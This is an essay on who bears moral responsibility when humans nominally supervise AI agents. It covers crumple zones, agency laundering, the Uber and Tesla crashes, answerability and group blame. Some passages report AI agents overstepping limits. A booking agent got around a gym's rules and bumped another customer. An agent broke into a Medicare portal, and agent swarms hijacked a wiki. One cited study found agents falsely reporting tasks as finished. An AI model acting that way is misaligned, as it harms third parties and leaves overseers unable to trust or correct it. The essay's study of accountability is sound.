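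Elish picked these accidents to illustrate moral crumple zones, so they can't show how common such cases are. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine. Its overdoses came from a software error, and the press blamed the computer, not the technician. She points out that the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely soon after a highly publicised accident. It also matters whether the operator could tell that something was wrong. The Therac-25 technicians couldn't, but the operators at Three Mile Island could. Both factors would count against Mara if the clinic noticed its loss the same morning and the request had been on her screen.

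Two recent papers apply the idea to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors, while the companies that provide the system disclaim later harms. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) reports the same structure in the documentation of software projects that use agents. The shift may also have a psychological cause. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people shift responsibility onto the human in a human-AI team because they see the AI as less autonomous.

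### Operators whose judgement the system has degraded

Elish mostly examines how people explain accidents, while Devitt (2023), writing about military AI, focuses more on what the system does to the operator before an accident. Armies tend to attribute unlawful killings of civilians to "bad apples", who meant to do it, or to "mad apples", who had lost the ability to make decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent people whom an institution has put in a position where they can't decide well. Others may then blame them unfairly, or they may blame themselves.

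On Devitt's account, people are blameworthy only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to make their own decision. Automation can undermine the first two conditions even when the operator has a clear screen and a working stop button. British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they were on watch, an effect researchers have studied since the Second World War. Large language models also present information in the form that people find easiest to take in, which makes users more likely to accept it, whatever the system's limits. Devitt concludes that an operator who can't critically examine the machine's output isn't informed enough to be responsible for the decision, whether in the loop or on it.

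Suppose Mara's agent attached a fluent explanation of why the change was safe to every request. She might review the requests less well than if she saw only the code, because code at least looks like something she should check. After six hours of accurate explanations, the one about the clinic would read like all the others.

Devitt's conclusion is too strong if it excuses everyone who was tired or too easily persuaded. A bank clerk who believes a confident colleague is still at fault if she had good reason to doubt him. The more an operator's judgement was degraded, the more that should excuse her, but it excuses her completely only if she could not reasonably have been expected to resist the effect. Devitt herself makes an exception for people who caused their own ignorance.

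### Agency laundering

A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) describes a more deliberate way of shifting blame. In its example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do it herself but doesn't want to face the angry specialists, so she hands the decision to a committee of people she knows want the subject gone. When the specialists complain, she says it was the committee's decision.

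According to Rubel and his co-authors, a person launders her agency if:

1. she is morally responsible for some matter;
2. she makes sure that another person, process or thing plays a part in causing the outcome;
3. she presents it, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable;
4. this obscures how much she herself caused;
5. as a result, she fails to account properly for something she is responsible for.

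The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Another head of department might also expect a committee to abolish the subject, but appoint it because she believes in deciding such things democratically. She can fully account for what she did by explaining why she appointed it. The first head's explanation for appointing the committee leaves out her real aim, which was to get a particular result without having to defend it.

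Rubel and colleagues' main real-world case is from 2017, when the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target a category called "Jew hater", and that its software suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook replied that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles. Rubel and colleagues call this reply laundering because it drew attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decision to run the system with so little supervision.

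In that case a company hid behind a machine, but the definition also covers a company that hides behind a person. Imagine that Mara's managers tell clinics that "a human reviews every change", although they know that nobody can review a change in 24 seconds. When the records vanish, they announce that the reviewer made a mistake. They would be using Mara's approval the way the head of department used the committee. If they had sincerely believed in the reviews, and now explained openly why they set that pace, they would be guilty of bad planning but not of laundering. Mara's queue and her part in the loss would be the same in both cases.

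In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, warns of "responsibility laundering", in which an agent's owner tries to avoid blame by saying that the agent did it. He wants every agent to have a publicly named human owner who has real authority and can stop it at any time without being penalised. If a company published Mara's name without giving her that authority, it would only make her easier to blame.

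### Attributions that misfire

Elish and Rubel's group both assume that blame has gone to the wrong person or stopped too soon. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who build and study AI, describes a more basic failure. Holding an AI agent accountable is "conceptually incomplete" because the agent can't understand or take in the consequences. A fairer or more thorough inquiry wouldn't help, because the agent never met a precondition of responsibility.

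The same could be true of a human supervisor. The paper adds that AI systems can remove the conditions for independent moral reasoning in the people who defer to them. If Mara had no chance to form a view about the clinic's records, it would also be a mistake to ask why she thought the deletion was acceptable, because she had no opinion about it.

However, unlike an agent, Mara is capable of moral reasoning and only lacked the chance to use it on one request. She could still consider in the evening whether anyone should be doing her job. The argument may therefore excuse her for a single click, but not for staying in the job or keeping quiet about it.

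### The Uber test driver

The best-known prosecution of someone supervising an autonomous system is that of Rafaela Vasquez. She was at the wheel of one of Uber's self-driving test cars as the backup driver, which made her a human on the loop. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it treated her as a new object and lost track of where she had been going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times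 and their drivers had encountered pedestrians doing this there.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to guard against false alarms and let the driver take over. After that second it was too late to avoid a collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to soften one. The Volvo had its own emergency brakes, which might have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched them off because their radar might interfere with Uber's. About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had installed cameras to film its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

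Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video throughout. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails. The agency also wrote that humans are "very poor" at this kind of monitoring. Under its own rules, the NTSB finds causes and doesn't assign blame, though readers can easily mistake "probable cause" for a finding of blame.

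Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony, and declined to charge Uber. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The defence also said she had been looking at work messages on another phone, but the NTSB's evidence pointed to her personal phone. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez's "one job and one job only" was to watch the road.

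Devitt treats Vasquez as a "cooked apple" because Uber expected a kind of attention that decades of research had found unrealistic. She also writes that a judge found Vasquez solely liable, but the case ended in a plea agreement, so Vasquez's fault was never weighed against Uber's at trial.

The case fits Elish's pattern in one respect, because Uber had removed several safeguards and only the driver went to court. But Vasquez was not a nominal supervisor. She had a brake pedal, a clear view of a lit road and probably enough time to react. She chose to stream a video for the whole trip, which is different from the drift in attention anyone might have on a quiet road. She was at fault, but so was Uber, which later made safety changes that she could not have made herself. When it resumed testing, it put a second person back in each car, left the Volvo's emergency brakes on and installed a camera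 that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A jury in Florida, unlike the court in Arizona, divided the fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed but still needs an attentive driver. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

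The couple's side sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault, but in August 2025 the jury found the company 33% to blame, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported, which left 67% for McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down the award:

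| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and several outside parties filed briefs supporting the company on 9 July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million. After those filings, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

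The two cases came out differently partly because one was criminal and the other civil. The criminal court had to decide whether Vasquez had committed a crime, and Uber's failings could at most reduce her sentence. The civil jury could consider the driver and the manufacturer together and give each a share of the fault. So whether blame stops at the nearest human depends partly on whether the court can assign any to others. The 33% that the jury assigned to Tesla is a share of legal fault for one crash, not a measure of how much moral blame the company deserves.

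### Blameless, less to blame, or not the most to blame

People who defend a nominal supervisor may mean that she is blameless, that she is less to blame than she would otherwise be, or that other people are more to blame than she is. Mara's case can be changed to fit each of these claims.

If, through no fault of her own, the request looked harmless and she had no time to investigate, she is blameless. If it plainly named the patient records but reached her in the eighth hour of her shift, with a note from the agent calling it routine, she could have caught the problem with some effort. She is to blame, but less than someone who was rested and properly informed. Now suppose she understood the request and approved it because she wanted to go home, while her manager had ignored three warnings and cancelled the backups to save money. He may be more to blame than she is, but his conduct does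 not excuse her.

One person's moral blame doesn't shrink because someone else is also to blame. If two people plan a burglary and a third joins them, the first two don't become less guilty. This is easy to miss because a jury's percentages have to add up to 100, so a larger share for Tesla means a smaller share for McGee.

The accidents Elish describes mainly support the claim that others deserve more blame than they get, and only partly the claim that the operators deserve less. Devitt argues for reduced blame and, in extreme cases, none. Agency laundering is a fault of the people who hide behind someone else, so it doesn't by itself establish anything about that person's blame. To show that a supervisor is blameless, her defenders have to look at what she in particular knew and could do.

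A lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, makes the opposite mistake in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). The lawyer argues that the punitive award has no legal basis and points out that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But Tesla can be blameworthy enough to deserve punishment even if McGee is more to blame. The group's separate claim that Tesla did nothing reprehensible is a better argument, because if true it would be a reason against punishment whatever McGee had done.

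### Knowingly taking an empty role

The main reply is that some supervisors knowingly accepted a nominal role. Suppose Mara's company offers a retired database engineer a generous fee to act as its "responsible human". He will receive a weekly total of the agent's changes but will have no power to stop any of them. He knows that the company wants his name to reassure its clients. He doesn't need the money, because he has a good pension, but he accepts. When the clinic loses its records, he can hardly excuse himself by saying that he had no control, because he knew that when he took the fee.

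His fault differs from that of someone who carelessly approves a deletion, because he helped give the clinic a false assurance. If the clinic kept no backups of its own because it relied on his name, he is partly to blame for the loss because he lent his name. If nobody had heard of him and the company would have run the agent the same way without him, he still acted dishonestly, but his dishonesty is harder to connect to the loss.

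The reply is much weaker against Mara. She could catch the obvious errors, so her role wasn't completely empty, and she may have taken the job believing she could do it properly. If she kept quiet once she knew better, and let clients keep trusting the reviews, she is partly to blame for the pretence. She is still less to blame than the engineer, who knew from the start and could easily have refused.

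Nor does the reply apply to Vasquez. Her role had real power, and her fault lay in how she used it.

This argument also does little to excuse the company, even when it shows that the supervisor is to blame. Whoever designed the engineer's job knew before he did that it involved no real supervision, and offered it to him for that reason.

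## The view that a supervisor must answer even when not at fault

Suppose again that the request to delete the clinic's records looked like a routine removal of duplicates, and that even the most careful reviewer would have approved it. Mara is not to blame. But if a patient asked her why she approved it, most people would find it cold of her to reply that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with her. Some philosophers think that reply would also be wrong, because she owes the patient an answer even though she did her job properly.

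The most developed version of this view is strict moral answerability, which Maximilian Kiener introduced in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024). The word "strict" comes from law, where courts can convict people of some offences without proof of negligence.

### Strict moral answerability

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child and kills him through no fault of his own. Williams was interested in the special regret that such a driver would feel. Kiener asks what the driver owes other people, and argues that someone must answer for a harm if:

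1. she caused it or contributed to it;
2. she had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver meets both conditions because everyone who drives has an obligation to prevent collisions. He meets them even though he did everything the obligation required.

The driver owes the child's family an explanation of why he acted as he did, some assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in the death. If the facts are clear, a sentence or two may be enough. Kiener thinks the family can demand this even if they already know that the driver was careful, because they are entitled to hear it from him. An eyewitness might describe the accident more accurately, but only the driver can give his own reasons.

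This differs from strict liability in law, under which the owner of the laboratory might have to pay no matter how careful everyone was. The driver can clear himself of blame by showing that he took care, but he can't refuse to discuss what happened.

Kiener's argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but can't, the reason doesn't disappear. He should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. Gardner calls this doing the next best thing. The driver can't bring the child back, but he can avoid treating the death as no concern of his, which would further insult the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as a proof. A sceptic could reply that a decent person would talk to the family out of kindness, which isn't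 a form of responsibility, and that the family has no right to an answer.

Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, objects that people can answer only for what reflects their judgement. When the driver looks back, he finds no decision that he should have made differently, and at the moment of the accident he had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against hitting the child. Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, reply that he had an earlier opportunity, because he could respond to the danger that lorries pose to children by taking precautions, such as checking his brakes. They hold that anyone with an obligation to guard against a type of harm has had such an opportunity, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident.

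That last claim is doubtful for nominal supervisors, because an employer can tell someone to guard against a harm without giving her the means to do it. If Mara could have studied the agent's past errors or warned her manager about the pace, she owes the patients an account of whether she did. If she could do neither, she seems to have had no earlier opportunity, and perhaps she never had the obligation. The argument works much better for whoever decided how the agent would run.

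### Responsibility abundance

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible for what learning machines do. Kiener thinks the usual problem is the opposite, which he calls responsibility abundance. In one of his examples, an engineer called Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear. The software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, so Carol and Dan both contributed to it. Both also had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both must answer for this one. In a real case, the same would apply to testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants.

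Dan's duty to answer doesn't reduce Carol's. Kiener allows that a person's small contribution may make her duty less pressing, or make it reasonable to question someone else first, but it doesn't remove the duty. He excludes people who didn't cause the harm but would have if someone else hadn't. So Mara's colleague at the next desk owes the clinic no answer, even if he would have approved the same request.

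An abundance of people who owe an answer is a problem because nobody has time to question them all, and questioning only a few seems arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that someone could solve this by volunteering to answer. Baum and colleagues consider the problem manageable because it concerns only the order in which to question people who all owe an answer.

The order matters a great deal for Mara because her name is on the approval and she is the easiest person to find. But answering first is not as bad as being blamed first. If she explains that she had 24 seconds per request, the clinic learns whom to question next.

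### Rules for a secretary agent

A person who runs an agent without approving its actions may have even more to answer for. Baum and colleagues develop this point with the case of a research head whose "secretary agent" handles her correspondence under rules set in advance. If the agent deals with 40 items an hour and she needs 90 seconds to approve each, approving them all takes the whole hour.

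Checking every action might not even prevent the worst harms, because some of them build up from actions that are individually reasonable. In one version of the example, the agent declines meetings because the slot is taken or the topic seems minor. Over a week, a disproportionate number of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. In another version, it forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each of whom has some reason to see it, until confidential work is circulating widely. The research head could have approved each action without noticing the pattern.

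Baum and colleagues call her written rules a normative agenda. It contains four kinds of instruction, which she might fill in like this:

- what the agent is for, such as keeping up with her correspondence without neglecting her students;
- what it may and may not do, such as never sending a draft outside the group;
- what to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as that teaching matters more to her than publicity;
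- when to stop and ask her, such as when it is about to decline a second student in a week.

When the supervisor reads the logs afterwards, she will often find that she cared about something she never wrote down. She may not have thought to mention students until she saw how many the agent had turned away. In terms of meaningful human control, the rules are meant to make the agent track her lasting commitments as well as the reasons for each action.

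Baum and colleagues argue that she fulfils her obligation to guard against harm by writing, checking and revising these rules. If a draft reaches the wrong person, they would ask whether her rules protected what her role required her to protect and whether she checked the logs often enough for the risks involved, rather than whether she foresaw that particular message.

This is demanding, and it requires an agent that follows the rules and keeps accurate, readable records. Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet these requirements. They cite *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which researchers attacked working agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. A research head who relied on such reports would be correcting her rules based on false information. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should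 wait to deploy a high-risk agent if effective oversight requires rules set in advance and nobody can yet make the agent follow them.

### Who answers for which failure

Things can go wrong at four points, and Baum and colleagues assign each failure to the research head or to the provider, the company that supplies the agent. With the secretary agent, the failures might look like this:

| Failure | Example | Who answers for it |
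|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never wrote that students take priority | The research head |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the system turned it into a crude keyword filter | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent had a clear rule against sending out drafts and sent one anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The logs showed the pattern for weeks and she didn't read them | The research head, or the provider if the logs were unreadable |

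If the supervisor was careless in writing the rules or reading the logs, she can be blamed in the ordinary way. If she did both well and the harm happened anyway, she is not to blame but must still answer for it. She and the provider may both owe a full answer for the same harm.

A student whom the agent turned away can therefore ask the supervisor why. She might justify the refusals, perhaps because a deadline came first. She might offer an excuse, admitting that the rules should have mentioned students but explaining why she could not reasonably have known that. She could deny that the agent did it, say that the matter lay outside her role, or apologise. The student still has the right to ask even if nobody can work out why the agent declined a particular meeting.

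Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), describes a similar problem with a real personal agent whose user wanted gym classes. The agent got around the gym's limit on how far ahead customers could book, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. Perhaps the user should have told the agent to leave other people's bookings alone, though a provider could reasonably build in that rule for everyone. The gym's booking system also allowed this. The customer who lost their place could ask the user, the provider and the gym for an explanation.

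Mara's job fits this scheme less well, because other people wrote the agent's rules and she only approves single actions. Her managers are closer to the research head. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They say it would need further work to cover several people sharing oversight, or an organisation in the research head's place. Mara's company involves both.

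### Moral entanglement and taking responsibility

Other philosophers don't base the duty to respond on an obligation to take precautions. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) imagines a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to have misunderstood what being a parent involves.

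Goetze calls their relation to the child's behaviour moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Engineers who build an autonomous system are entangled with it because they choose its training data and goals and decide when its training is complete. They should therefore take on some of a guilty person's duties, such as apologising, offering compensation, explaining what happened and changing the system. Goetze had already distinguished accepting fault from assuming obligations in *Moral entanglement* (2021), and the parents at the dinner only assume obligations.

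Goetze's account covers more people than Kiener's. An employee who had nothing to do with her company's pollution may still have some reason to apologise for it. The reason is stronger when the connection matters more to who the person is, so parents usually owe more for their children than citizens owe for their country. Oddly, this means that if Mara sees her job only as a way to pay the rent, she has less reason to respond to the clinic than a colleague who takes pride in the same work, though both clicked the same button. Kiener's account seems better here, because it depends on what she did and what her role required.

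In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), David Enoch distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. He argues that people can, by an act of will, make themselves responsible for things at the edge of their agency, such as a child's actions or consequences they could not foresee, and that they sometimes have a duty to do so. On this account, the lorry driver is not responsible for the death just after the accident happens, but he ought to take responsibility for it.

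If Mara refuses to speak to the clinic, Kiener's account implies that she is withholding an answer she already owed the patients, whereas on Enoch's she has not become responsible for the loss, though she may be doing wrong by refusing to become so. Kiener's account better explains why patients would demand an explanation from someone who has offered them nothing.

### The breach of a Medicare portal

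OpenAI's conduct after one of its agents broke into an Australian government website shows how a supervisor can fail to answer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

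The direct harm was probably small. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate data on health spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, according to SBS News's *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. This was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew. Albanese said this had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure,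 as Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

OpenAI seems to have failed to inspect its agent's work in the weeks before its staff found the breach, since it had a record of what the agent did but had not yet read it. In the weeks after, the company failed to answer for the breach, whether or not anyone there was to blame for it. In the passages that Information Age quotes from the email, OpenAI describes what the model did on the server and says it found no sign that the model had accessed patient records. This is closer to a report of events than to an answer in Kiener's sense, which would have to explain why OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards reach outside websites. The company did offer a briefing and supporting evidence.

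The government was slow too. Its staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office learned of it only after nine days. On Kiener's account, the agency that runs Medicare may owe the public an explanation for that delay and for leaving the portal open to attack, but this would not reduce what OpenAI owes.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters published the story. People answer for a harm partly to assure others that they take it seriously, and an admission forced by a journalist gives much less assurance.

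### Whether an answer is enough

Some critics think that answerability is too weak to close a responsibility gap. The clinic's patients may want someone to feel guilty or be punished, and Mara's explanation gives them neither. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both missing and needed. The movements of the planets, for example, leave no gap, because nobody needs to be responsible for them. He argues that answerability is a genuine form of responsibility, so responsibility is not missing. He adds that if people had a fair and workable way of demanding answers from everyone involved, it is unclear why they would also need to blame anyone who turned out not to be at fault. They could still blame anyone the answers showed to be at fault.

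This is convincing if nobody did anything wrong, since blame was then never fitting. It won't satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone to stand trial when an autonomous aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers. A commander who explains that he took every precaution has answered for the deaths, but Sparrow would still have no culprit. Strict answerability helps with the accountability gap, one of the four that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish, but not with the culpability gap. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation is also a separate matter, though it helps to know whom to ask for it.

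A more practical worry is that answers are easy to give. Mara's company could teach her to apologise well and then change nothing. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the rules and inspection records in their own proposal can similarly become a show of control for regulators. They say that the people affected need recognised standing to challenge what an agent did, and the resources to do so. Without these, the patients have a moral right to an answer but no way to get one from a company that prefers to stay silent.

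### Luck

Suppose two research heads write the same rules for their agents and read the logs with equal care. One agent exposes a collaborator's confidential draft through an exchange nobody could have anticipated, and the other never does. Only the first research head has to face an angry collaborator, and that seems to be just bad luck.

Baum and colleagues admit that their approach redistributes luck without removing it, since a supervisor is lucky if her rules cover the cases that come up. In their view, she must answer for whatever falls within her role, however it turns out, and luck affects only whether she can justify or excuse what happened. Her rules are not negligent just because they failed to cover something she could not reasonably have anticipated. Baum and colleagues add that taking on any role means accepting some luck.

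Their reply understates the role of luck. On Kiener's conditions, a person must answer for a harm only if she contributed to it, so the second research head has nothing to answer for, and luck decides which of the two must answer. But luck decides much less than it does on Porter's view, where an unlucky owner can be to blame for a crash because her errand was trivial. On Kiener's view, the unlucky research head owes a difficult conversation, and she can keep her reputation.

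Mara has more to lose from such a conversation. Her employer might dismiss her for speaking openly about the workload, and patients might take an apology as a confession. Her managers also owe the patients an answer, and they could reduce these risks for her by giving theirs first.

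## The view that the group is responsible, and how its responsibility reaches members

The clinic signed its contract with Mara's company, and the clinic's patients may blame the company more than anyone who works there. The company promised safe storage, bought the agent, set the pace of review and approved the deletion. Different people handled these steps, and some of them may have since left. If the company itself can be morally responsible, the patients can justifiably blame it even if every employee has an excuse.

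The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes a dispute between individualists, who think that only individual people can be morally responsible, and collectivists, who think that a group such as a corporation can be responsible independently of its members. Both sides can accept that a court may fine the company, because a fine requires only liability, but they disagree about whether the company can deserve blame. If it can, a further question is whether Mara shares that blame.

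### What makes a group fit to be blamed

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential defence of the collectivist view in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) begins by defining an agent as something that has some states that represent how things are and others that set goals, and that acts on both. Even a thermostat meets this definition, because it registers the temperature, has a target and switches on the heating. A company also qualifies, because it keeps accounts, adopts plans and carries them out. A crowd of pedestrians and people who happen to carry a sofa downstairs together are not group agents, because the only agents there are the individuals.

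Some philosophers think talk of a company's goals is shorthand. Anthony Quinton held that when we say the working class is determined to resist a law, we mean that most workers are. List replies that economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents with goals, and that if a science needs a property for its explanations, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real. But economists also rely on simplifications they know to be false, which weakens this argument.

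An agent can be blamed only if it meets three conditions, which List treats as necessary and together sufficient:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge what is right and wrong and be guided by those judgements.
- **Relevant information:** it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or can reasonably get it.
- **Free choice:** it has the freedom and control that its choices require.

The last two are close to the knowledge and control conditions for individuals. A company can meet the moral agency condition through its procedures, for example if an ethics committee reviews new products and managers have to act on its findings. Mara's company might not meet it if nobody there has the job of asking whether a deletion could hurt a patient, and complaints about the workload go unread. List suggests that powerful organisations in high-stakes settings should have to prove they meet the conditions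 before they get a licence to operate.

List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy at every level, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the deaths. List argues that this doesn't prove the company is responsible for the rest, because the shortfall might just be an unfortunate fact about morality. He imagines a stampede in a town centre that nobody could have foreseen, in which the pedestrians, the police and the council all behaved properly. Nobody is responsible for the injuries, even if people want someone to blame. The ferry company is to blame only if it met the three conditions.

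Sparrow argues that a machine can't be responsible because it can't suffer. This creates a problem for the view that the group is responsible, since List believes that companies have no experiences either. By Sparrow's standard, Mara's company is no more responsible than the aircraft that bombed surrendering soldiers. List's conditions don't mention suffering, and he would punish companies with fines and restrictions on what they may do. These punishments can make a company change its behavior but can't make it feel guilty, so patients who want that will still have to look for a person.

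### A panel of two people and an AI system

List uses a puzzle about voting to challenge the individualist view that a company's responsibility is the sum of its members' responsibility. An individualist may think this because a company acts only through its members. Legal scholars first described the puzzle in courts with several judges, but it also arises when one of the voters is a machine.

Suppose a welfare office may stop a benefit payment only if the claimant's income is too high and the office has served proper notice. A panel of two officials, Lena and Omar, and an AI system decides each question by majority vote, and the answers determine whether the payment stops.

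| Member | Income too high? | Notice served? | Should the payment stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | Yes | No | No |
| Omar | No | Yes | No |
| AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority finds that the income is too high, and a majority finds that the office served notice, so the payment stops. But Lena and Omar both think it should continue. In List's version, with three judges and three questions, the court can reach a verdict that every judge rejects.

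The office could avoid this by voting directly on whether to stop the payment. But it would then continue the payment while officially holding that both conditions for stopping it were met. The claimant's neighbour, who lost her own payment on the same two findings, could fairly complain. In general, a group that decides several connected questions can't always follow the majority on every question and stay consistent.

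Suppose that stopping the payment was a mistake and the claimant couldn't pay his rent. Lena and Omar can each point out that they were against it. Most philosophers would not blame the AI system. The office, however, made the decision by its own procedure and could have chosen a different one. If it meets List's conditions, it can be to blame for a decision that neither official supported.

### What it costs to rule out gaps

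Some philosophers would hold the officials responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if she is capable of acting autonomously, her conduct helped to cause that feature, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to help cause it. Lena's vote on income helped to stop the payment, because without it the panel would have found the income acceptable, and she could have voted the other way. The same is true of Omar's vote on notice. On this account, both are therefore responsible, and there is no gap in responsibility.

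But Lena would have had to vote against what she believed. Braham and van Hees think such strategic voting can be a reasonable option, whereas Pettit assumes in his version of the puzzle that it isn't. Strategic voting seems acceptable on a committee choosing a logo, but Lena's vote is a finding of fact about someone's income, and a false finding might mislead the next official who opens the file. Her better option was to tell the panel before the vote that both officials wanted the payment to continue, and to ask for a delay. If the rules allowed that and she said nothing, she is at fault for her silence.

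Some gaps may remain even if members are allowed to vote untruthfully. Duijf and Van De Putte investigated this possibility, and *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) credits them with finding the exact conditions under which gaps occur in votes of this kind.

Braham and van Hees also prove that ruling out gaps has a price. Their theorem covers procedures that combine several people's choices into one of at least three possible outcomes. Such a procedure might have these properties:

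- **No dictator:** no single person can force whatever outcome she likes.
- **Completeness:** for every feature of every outcome, at least one person is responsible.
- **Uniformity:** everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is responsible for the same features.

Any group decision procedure that has no dictator and never leaves a gap in responsibility must sometimes make members responsible for different parts of the result, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation.

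They illustrate it with an economics department choosing between Alice, Ben and Charlie. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Alice and Ben both work on social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, and Charlie is an econometrician. A colleague who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist, because she could have voted for Charlie, but she isn't responsible for hiring a man. A colleague who voted for Charlie shares responsibility for hiring a man, but not for hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for everything about the appointment. Likewise, in the welfare office, Lena is responsible for the finding on income and Omar for the finding on notice.

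Fragmentation makes it hard to divide the blame. If the claimant wants compensation, somebody has to decide how much Lena's finding mattered compared with Omar's, and each of them has a reason to play down their own. Braham and van Hees still prefer fragmentation to gaps or a dictator. Mara's company can't avoid the choice by blaming her, because she can only block changes, not make them, and so is far from being a dictator.

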